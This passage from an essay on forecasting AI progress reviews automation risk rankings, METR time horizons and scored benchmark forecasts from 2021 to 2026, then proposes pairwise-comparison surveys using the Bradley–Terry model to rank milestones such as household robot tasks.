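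The best-known ranking is in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine learning researchers marked 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on nine features of these jobs, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. About 47% of American workers were in jobs with a probability above 70%, which Frey and Osborne thought could be automatable in perhaps a decade or two. The model reproduced the group's labels well, but this only shows that it had learned their opinions.

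*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for language models. People and GPT-4 rated whether a language model, with or without extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A job's *exposure* is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. The table uses the human ratings and includes tasks that need extra software.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | Share of tasks exposed to language models |
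|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 99% | 100% |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 100% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 100% |

The columns measure different things. A dishwashing machine can replace a dishwasher without any language model, and a writer who works twice as fast still has a job. But Frey and Osborne named creative work as one of three obstacles to automation, and writing is now among the most common uses of AI. I picked these rows because they are extreme, so they don't show how much the two rankings usually differ.

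Employment data give some support to rankings like Frey and Osborne's. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, looked at 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using later risk estimates built on the same expert labels. Employment grew by 6% in jobs at high risk and by 18% in jobs at low risk. The difference is in the predicted direction, though trade and changing tastes also affect employment, and few of the high-risk jobs disappeared.

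Exposure scores agree quite well with what people use AI for. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and scored how well AI could help with each occupation. Its scores had a correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores of 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across broad groups of occupations. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found that tasks with the highest exposure rating made up 68% of the observed use of the company's model Claude, and tasks rated unexposed made up 3%.

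This is a fairly easy test, because chatbots can't do physical tasks such as washing dishes. The higher correlation for broad groups suggests that much of the agreement comes from separating office work from manual work. The raters had also seen GPT-4, so they were describing a method that already existed. High exposure also doesn't mean high use. In computing and mathematics, the raters thought 94% of tasks were feasible, but Claude was covering about 33%.

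A forecast about a whole job can be wrong even when the forecast about one of its tasks is reasonable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than before. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

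All these rankings rest on opinions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured difficulty instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on many of them. The tasks took people from a few seconds to eight hours or more. The researchers then ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the tasks.

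The longer a task took people, the less often models succeeded. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models. METR summarises each model by its *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model then available had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months.

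If that trend held, it would turn human times directly into forecast dates. If *L* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is today's horizon and *D* is the doubling time, models reach a 50% success rate on the task after

*D* × log₂(*L* / *h*)

With a horizon of one hour, a four-hour task is two doublings away and a sixteen-hour task is four. At seven months per doubling, the tasks are 14 and 28 months away. At four months per doubling, they are 8 and 16 months away. The doubling time changes both dates but not their order, so it corresponds to the shared pace error in the earlier model, and the time a task takes a person corresponds to difficulty.

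The 83% is high partly because the tasks range so widely in length, and it's easy to predict that models will do better on a ten-second task than on an eight-hour one. If the tasks covered half the range of times on a logarithmic scale, with the same scatter, human time would explain only about 55% of the variation. With a quarter of the range, it would explain about 23%. Averaging over 13 models also hides how individual models differ. So human time should be quite good at predicting whether models will do better on a one-hour task than on a ten-hour one, but almost no help in comparing a three-hour task with a four-hour one.

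The tasks were also clearly specified, and a program could score most of them. The people timed were often new to the code they worked on. Someone who knows a project well may finish in a fraction of the time, which would change the task's place in the ranking without making it easier for a model.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

A ranking can be right on average and still mislead people about particular tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They scored each question for difficulty and checked the scores against the answers of human volunteers. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. But they were not reliably right even on the easiest questions, and newer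 models had improved more on hard questions than on easy ones.

This matters for predicting the order of milestones because people expect skills to be nested. We assume that a person who can do long sums can also do short ones, and someone who assumes the same about a model will think it has already reached the easier milestone. The newest models in the study date from 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in addition, but that doesn't make the assumption safer in principle.

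*Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested whether models succeed and fail where people expect them to. Participants saw whether a person or model had answered one question correctly, then guessed whether the same person or model would get another right. The study collected about 19,000 of these guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses were predictable, but models did not always perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because its correct answers made people too confident that it would get others right. The study used exam-style questions, not work tasks, but a forecaster who sees an impressive demonstration has to make the same kind of guess.

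### Expert ratings and measured results

Difficulty ratings for mathematics problems are a surprisingly poor guide to the order in which machines solve them. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians sort into levels, from advanced student work to research. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, with a tool for running code, solved just over 32% of all the problems and just over 28% of those in the hardest level. About a quarter of the problems were in that level, so the model must have solved about 33% of the others. Pairing each problem in the hardest level with each one below it gives a concordance of only 0.56.

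The mathematicians were partly rating how much a person has to learn before starting, and a model has already been trained on the textbooks. The result also comes from a single model, whose maker paid to have the problems created.

In competitive programming, unlike on FrontierMath, models solved the harder problems after the easier ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 584 contest problems, most of them rated for difficulty by how human contestants had done rather than by expert judgment. The best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. A few months later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest. The difference from FrontierMath may come from measuring difficulty instead of judging it, or from contest problems being more alike, but two cases are too few to distinguish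 these explanations.

### Comparing different kinds of task

The clearest evidence on how kinds of task compare comes from applying METR's method outside software. Kwa (2025), in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, estimated horizons on nine sets of tasks. Models had roughly similar horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even at the lower figure, ten minutes of clicking through menus was as hard for a model as nearly seven hours of programming. He also estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months, much more slowly than horizons on software tasks. The exact ratios are uncertain because he had only rough estimates of human times for several sets, but no plausible error in those times would remove a 40-fold gap.

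In the terms of the earlier model, the difficulty of a task for machines is then

*d* = log *L* + *k*

where *L* is again the time it takes a person and *k* is a constant for that kind of task. For two programming tasks, *k* cancels and human time gives the order, provided the times differ by a factor of several. For a programming task and a household task, *k* doesn't cancel, and it can easily be larger than the difference in human times. Differences in pace make *k* change from year to year, so measuring it once would not be enough.

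A software company can therefore rank its projects by asking programmers how long each would take. Ranked the same way, folding a basket of laundry, which takes perhaps ten minutes, would come far ahead of a proof that takes a mathematician two years.

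## Forecasts of AI progress one to five years ahead, 2021 to 2026

Many of the forecasts discussed so far took decades to check. Since 2021, several groups have published AI forecasts that look only one to five years ahead, usually with probabilities. The samples are small, and some groups scored their own forecasts.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. On 13 August she scored all ten forecasts herself on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The table gives her verdicts, with one update to December.

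| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: not done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a coherent plot: close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass at a festival: not done |
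| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a game as good as an admired classic: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done in July | Write a paper that a top journal would publish: ambiguous in August, done by December on a generous reading |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody reporting it, and Sol's was that this was unlikely. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write a paper. Proofs of famous conjectures followed in the autumn, which removes the doubt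 about the agents' mathematics but not about their writing.

The wording also changed slightly after the January post on Planned Obsolescence, which said the Slay the Spire program had to match "a top player". In August it had to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier. The program still fell well short, winning six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels up.

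No harder task clearly came before its easier partner, but this is weak evidence that Cotra can rank tasks. In three of the five pairs, being able to do the harder task implies, or nearly implies, being able to do the easier one. She calls the long film more or less a superset of the short one, and thinks she set the two thresholds too close together. An agent that can organise a wedding can presumably organise a child's party, and a program that can make an excellent game can probably make a poor one. Even without this overlap, the order could hold by chance. If each of the ten tasks had an independent 50% chance of being done within the year, there would be a 24% chance that no field had only its harder task done.

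Mathematics is the only field where the order is in real doubt. Nobody could solve the Olympiad problem before the July contest, and the run of research results had begun by about June. AI may have been capable of the harder task first.

Pairs from different fields are a better test. Cotra gave all the easier tasks one probability and all the harder tasks a lower one, which makes 25 pairs of an easier and a harder task. If we count the visual novel as done and date the research paper to September, 17 of these pairs can be compared, and 15 are in the right order, a concordance of 0.88. Both mistakes involve the research paper, which arrived before the birthday party and the four-minute film. If the visual novel doesn't count, 10 of 13 pairs are right. Including pairs of tasks that Cotra gave the same probability lowers the 0.88 to 0.72.

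The film verdicts date from August. According to the State of AI Report (2026), an AI-made short called *Thanksgiving Day* won the public vote at the Frame Forward competition, but the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash. The vote suggests audiences can like AI films, but Cotra's tasks require the AI to make the whole film from a one-paragraph prompt.

Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, game play and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. In January the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's measure, meaning it succeeded half the time at programming tasks that take people that long. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which by early March she considered clearly too low.

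A year earlier she had made the opposite mistake. In December 2024 she forecast results on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for the end of 2025, and she overestimated progress on nearly all of them. Correcting her 2026 forecasts for that error would have made them worse.

### Stretching the dates in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI automates programming in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person at everything, arrives by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

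The group then kept the order of events but lengthened the timeline. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's rate, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. Because the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This treats the whole miss as a shared pace error, but the size of the miss varied a lot from one measure to another.

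| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points the scenario predicted. The valuation took about three times as long as predicted to reach $500 billion, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. METR's time horizons (at an 80% success rate) were on pace compared with a corrected version of the group's model, but at 66% of the predicted pace compared with the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

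The 65% also depends on the averaging method. The group first averaged within each category so that computing power, the subject of seven of its 15 numerical predictions, wouldn't dominate. Without that step, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Stretching the timeline in the same way with 84% would put the takeoff between about mid-2027 and mid-2028, a range that ends a year earlier than the group's.

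Cotra was more cautious. Although the milestones had come sooner than she expected, she did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes such as the full automation of AI research. One reason was that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same caution applies to AI 2027, whose early forecasts cover measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, while its later events depend on how much AI speeds up research.

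Stretching the dates would be better justified if the multiplier from 2025 also fitted 2026. In the group's model, run at the scenario's speed, AI can complete three-week programming tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Applying the same multiplier moves that date to about the end of 2027, which gives a clear test. In May 2026 the best measured figure was about three hours, so reaching three working weeks would take more than five more doublings.

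Good measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would also help, since the rest of the scenario depends on this. The group found that this speed-up was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The evidence conflicts. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff said AI had doubled their coding speed.

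Lastly, somebody would have to check the order of the scenario's steps, few of which had come due by late 2025. Many of the steps also largely depend on earlier ones, because automated programming makes the faster research possible. The order is more likely to be wrong for events that do not depend on one another, such as advances in hacking and reactions from governments.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is some encouraging evidence that forecasters can get the order right. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and then agents, and they arrived in that order. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up while his political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. People also remember the scenario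 because it did well, and nobody has counted how many similar scenarios from that time failed. If Nardo is right, stretching AI 2027's timeline is safer for its technical forecasts than for its political ones.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reported the first results, which surprised nearly everyone.

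| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams from school to professional level) | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video recognition test, and somewhat slower only on a test of recognising images altered to fool the program. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026. The MATH score of 50.3%, reached four years before the forecast date, was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

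The forecasters got the order of the two benchmarks wrong in percentage points. They expected MMLU to gain 13 points and MATH six, but MMLU gained 24 and MATH gained 43. They got the order right if gains are measured as ratios, because they expected MATH to nearly double and MMLU to rise by less than a third. The two measures can rank benchmarks differently when the starting scores are very different, so a forecaster has to say in advance which one is meant.

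The scoring date matters even more. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH score from about 7% to 50% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the MATH score would have barely risen, the forecast for it would have been too high, and MMLU would have improved faster than MATH by either measure.

The second round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with three other sets. The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but assigned almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. Both scores rose about 18 points that year, so there was almost no difference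 in progress for forecasters to rank.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses these contests as evidence about which kinds of forecaster to trust, but they are weak evidence. The second round had only two questions, as Steinhardt points out, and he was both a contestant and the judge.

### The AI 2025 survey

A survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the surveys described earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the outcomes.

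| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Respondents forecast the benchmark scores well. On the five benchmarks, the ranges they gave as 80% likely contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, though fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range. They did less well at forecasting which benchmarks would improve fastest. Leaving out RE-Bench, which uses a different scale, there are four benchmarks and six pairs to compare. Respondents expected the largest gain on FrontierMath, followed by OSWorld, SWE-bench and Cybench. The actual order was OSWorld, Cybench, FrontierMath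 and SWE-bench. The forecasts put three of the six pairs in the right order, a concordance of 0.5. Ranking the benchmarks by the share of the remaining gap that AI closed also gives three out of six.

The predicted order of the final scores looks much better, with five of six pairs right. But assuming no change would have produced the same ranking, because the benchmarks that started with the highest scores mostly finished with the highest.

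Even the count for speed is uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%. With the earlier figure, Cybench overtakes OSWorld and only two pairs are right. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks during the year.

The forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score by seven points and underestimated the Cybench score by 20, so no single correction for pace would have fixed both. Some had expected laboratories to withhold high Cybench scores to avoid scrutiny, a mistake about how companies would behave rather than how hard the tasks were. The forecasters also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

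In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, which turned out somewhat too high.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the three of its staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the same survey. They forecast Cybench particularly well, but each overestimated progress on SWE-bench or RE-Bench.

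### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts on global risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

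| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were most surprised by the Olympiad and least by reading comprehension, so they underestimated mathematics most, as respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys did. The table doesn't show which benchmarks saw the fastest progress, because a low probability can mean either that progress was fast or that the forecasters were very sure it would be slower.

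The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the errors ran in opposite directions in the two fields, they would distort a ranking that mixed AI and climate milestones.

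Individual forecasters did no better across the 38 questions than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which a trend is hard to beat. Forecasters' short-range accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little help in deciding whose distant forecasts to believe.

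Some of the long-range answers contradicted each other. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the 23 AI experts in a follow-up survey gave a 15% chance that AI would push world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070. They gave only a 5% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100, whatever the cause. The second event includes the first, so its probability can't be lower.

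The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

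This is a large error in pace, but it doesn't test whether the forecasters got the order right, because a model that reaches a long time horizon has also reached every shorter one. The panel's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the Mythos result. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for the 50% horizon up to early 2025, a model will reach eight hours in early 2027.

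## How to ask forecasters for an order as well as dates

The surveys described so far asked for dates or probabilities, so anyone who wanted the order had to work it out from those answers. A survey could ask for the order directly, which makes sense if people compare things more accurately than they estimate them.

### Do people compare better than they estimate?

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains how to turn comparisons into measurements. He assumed that a person's impression of an item, such as the quality of a handwriting sample, varies from one occasion to the next. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often people will put them in the wrong order, so the share of judgments that favour one sample shows how far apart the two are. In the simplest version of his law, the distance is √2 times the z-score for that share. If 76% of judgments favour one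 sample, the z-score is 0.71 and the samples are one unit apart. The earlier formula for the chance that a forecast order holds is the same law in reverse, going from a distance to a share.

This version assumes that people judge every item with the same consistency. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three samples, each judged 1.5 times as inconsistently as the one before. People put the second above the first 71% of the time, and the third above the second equally often, although the second gap is 50% larger. Forecasters interpret a vaguely worded milestone in different ways, so it will likewise seem closer to its neighbours than it is.

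*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested comparison against estimation in seven experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. Half of the tasks asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The other half showed the same questions in pairs and asked which answer was larger. The paper compared the two kinds of task by checking how often the numbers implied the wrong order. The table shows the five experiments with known answers.

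| Task | Wrong order when comparing | Wrong order when estimating | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

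Comparing was faster and more accurate than estimating on every task, though for spelling mistakes both methods were close to guessing. On three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five people at a time, and comparisons gave the better order on all three. For city distances, Kendall's tau was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with estimates. But when they used the answers to recover the actual quantities, estimates did about as well as comparisons for spelling mistakes.

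Combining many people's rankings helps too. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues asked 78 students to put ten items in order on each of 17 topics, such as the release dates of films. The average student had 13.3 of the 45 pairs wrong, a concordance of 0.70, and only about 1% of the rankings were perfect. They then combined the rankings using the Borda count, which adds up the points each item gets for its place in each ranking. The combined rankings had 7.5 pairs wrong on average, slightly fewer than the best student's 7.8.

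Four of the 23 tasks in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) were predictions, so nobody could look up the answers. Students ranked the 32 American football teams, the basketball teams in each of two conferences and the 21 contestants in a reality television show. A model based on Thurstone's combined their rankings. The combined ranking was always among the best, and for football it beat every student's. However, individual students did little better than chance, so outperforming them is not a demanding test.

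### Comparisons can be biased

Software developers often estimate a task by comparing it with another, but they can greatly underestimate the difference. Jørgensen, in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, gave 69 developers the specifications of two systems. The larger had taken more than 200 hours to build and the smaller less than 20. The median estimate was 40 hours among developers who estimated how many fewer hours the smaller system would need, and 80 among those who estimated how many more the larger would need. The actual difference was more than 180 hours.

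Which of two similar systems developers judged bigger depended on how the question was asked. When 35 developers estimated one system and then the other, the typical developer gave more hours to whichever came second, 66 more in one group and 70 more in the other. Jørgensen then asked 34 other developers what percentage of one system's hours the other would need, and the bias reversed. One group put system B at 78% of system A, and the other put A at 70% of B. Offering 45 students gift cards for accuracy, in a repeat of the 200-hour experiment, made little difference. The bias disappeared when Ukrainian developers compared the populations of Russia and Ukraine, which they knew well.

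In *Relative estimates of software development effort* (Jørgensen and Escott, 2022), 102 professional developers estimated the same tasks in either hours or story points, which rate a task's size relative to other tasks. The story-point estimates were less accurate and took longer. This does not necessarily contradict Shah and colleagues, because story points require estimating how many times larger one task is than another, which is harder than judging which is larger. Many developers also have years of practice in estimating hours, much more than AI researchers have in dating milestones.

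Asking forecasters how many times more likely one outcome is than another, as well as which is more likely, can still work. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons* (2016) reports two studies in which people made these judgments about possible outcomes, such as combinations of sunny weather and stock market gains. Probabilities calculated from these ratios were more accurate than those people gave directly.

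The most useful result for forecasting is that people can compare two things without knowing the size of either. The success of crowds applies less well to forecasts, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, such as students' mistakes about film dates, but not the errors that AI researchers share.

### Asking for the order

Survey organisers should start with a list of milestones from one field. They should define every milestone by the same standard, either feasibility or deployment, and leave out nested milestones because their order is certain.

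For each pair, forecasters then answer "Which comes first, and how sure are you?", giving their confidence as a probability between 50% and 100%. To counter the biases Jørgensen found, a computer should randomise the order of the two milestones in each question, and half of the forecasters should instead say which comes *later*.

Each forecaster needs to compare only some of the pairs. The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey of AI researchers make 741 pairs. If each of the 2,778 respondents had compared ten pairs, there would have been about 37 answers per pair. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each item with only a few others can be about as efficient as comparing it with all of them, as long as the comparisons link the items well. If only one pair links two halves of a list, the error grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square.

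### From answers to a scale

The Bradley–Terry model puts all the milestones on one scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1929 to rank competitors, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each milestone *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, which here means how early it tends to come, and the chance that *i* comes before *j* is

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Strengths are most useful on a logarithmic scale, where the distance between two milestones gives the odds of their order. If they are one unit apart, the easier milestone has a 73% chance of coming first. The chance rises to 88% at two units and 95% at three.

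Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a quick way to find the strengths. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the panel's average probability that *i* comes before *j*. Start with every strength at 1, then replace each in turn with

[sum over *j* of *wᵢⱼ* π*ⱼ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)] ÷ [sum over *j* of *wⱼᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)]

and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This fails if every forecaster is certain that one milestone comes before all the others, because its strength becomes infinite. Newman's remedy is a prior, which has the same effect as adding one win and one loss for each milestone against an imaginary average one.

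Suppose a panel compares four household tasks for robots, with these invented average answers:

| Pair | Chance that the first-named task comes first |
|---|---|
| Load a dishwasher, fold laundry | 75% |
| Load a dishwasher, make a bed | 80% |
| Load a dishwasher, cook a meal | 95% |
| Fold laundry, make a bed | 60% |
| Fold laundry, cook a meal | 90% |
| Make a bed, cook a meal | 80% |

The first pass raises the dishwasher's strength from 1 to 5. Once the strengths settle and we rescale them to a geometric mean of 1, they are 3.9 for the dishwasher, 1.4 for laundry, 0.91 for the bed and 0.20 for cooking. On a natural log scale with the dishwasher at zero and harder tasks higher, laundry is at 1.02, the bed at 1.46 and cooking at 2.99.

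The fitted scale reproduces all six answers to within about three percentage points. A poor fit would be a warning that the forecasters may have judged different pairs by different standards. That would probably be the case if a panel put the dishwasher before laundry, laundry before the bed and the bed before the dishwasher, because no single scale could fit those answers.

### From the scale to dates

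The scale contains no dates, so the organisers need to know how much longer the wait gets with each unit. They can estimate this from milestones already reached, preferably ones that the panel compared in an earlier survey, before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose the panel had put two such milestones two units apart, and robots reached them 2 and 4.5 years after that survey. The second wait was 2.25 times the first, so each unit multiplies the wait by 1.5. One pair is far too little evidence, so in practice the organisers would fit the multiplier to all the reached milestones they had. If the multiplier is near 1, the panel's order had little to do with the real waits.

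The pace needs its own distribution. The panel gives a date range only for the milestone it expects first, and the organisers widen that range according to how far off earlier forecast dates were. Suppose the median for the dishwasher is 4 years, with an 80% chance that the true pace is within a factor of 2.5 of the implied pace. Each task also has an item error with the standard deviation of 0.5 used earlier. Multiplying 4 years by 1.5 for every unit between the dishwasher and another task on the scale gives that task's date.

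| Task | Place on the scale | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a dishwasher | 0 | 4.0 years | 1.3 to 12 |
| Fold laundry | 1.02 | 6.1 years | 2.0 to 19 |
| Make a bed | 1.46 | 7.2 years | 2.4 to 22 |
| Cook a meal | 2.99 | 13.4 years | 4.4 to 41 |

The ranges for the dishwasher and cooking overlap a lot, but the panel can still be 95% sure of their order because most of the uncertainty is about the pace, which the two tasks share. Readers couldn't see this in an ordinary survey that published only the last two columns.

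Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher after two years instead of four. The organisers should shorten the other waits by less than half, since the robot may have succeeded early partly because the task was easier than the panel thought, which is not evidence about laundry. They should split the surprise in proportion to the two variances, which are 0.51 for the pace and 0.25 for the item error. Two thirds of the surprise, on a logarithmic scale, then counts as pace, so they should multiply the other waits by 0.63 instead of 0.5.

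Two years have also passed without the other three robots arriving, which is some evidence against a very fast pace. The last column accounts for this too.

| Task | Before | All dates halved | Surprise split | Also allowing for two years without the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | about 4.5 |
| Make a bed | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | about 5.2 |
| Cook a meal | 13.4 | 6.7 | 8.4 | about 9.4 |

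All waits in the table are measured from the day of the survey. When the dishwasher task is achieved early, the dates for the remaining tasks change a lot but their order stays the same, because the early result gives no information about whether laundry is easier than making a bed.

If a robot made a bed first instead, the organisers should suspect the scale as well as the pace, because the panel gave bed-making only a 20% chance of coming before the dishwasher task alone. They should find out which method the robot used and ask the panel to compare the remaining tasks again.

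### Gaps, conditions, canaries and Delphi

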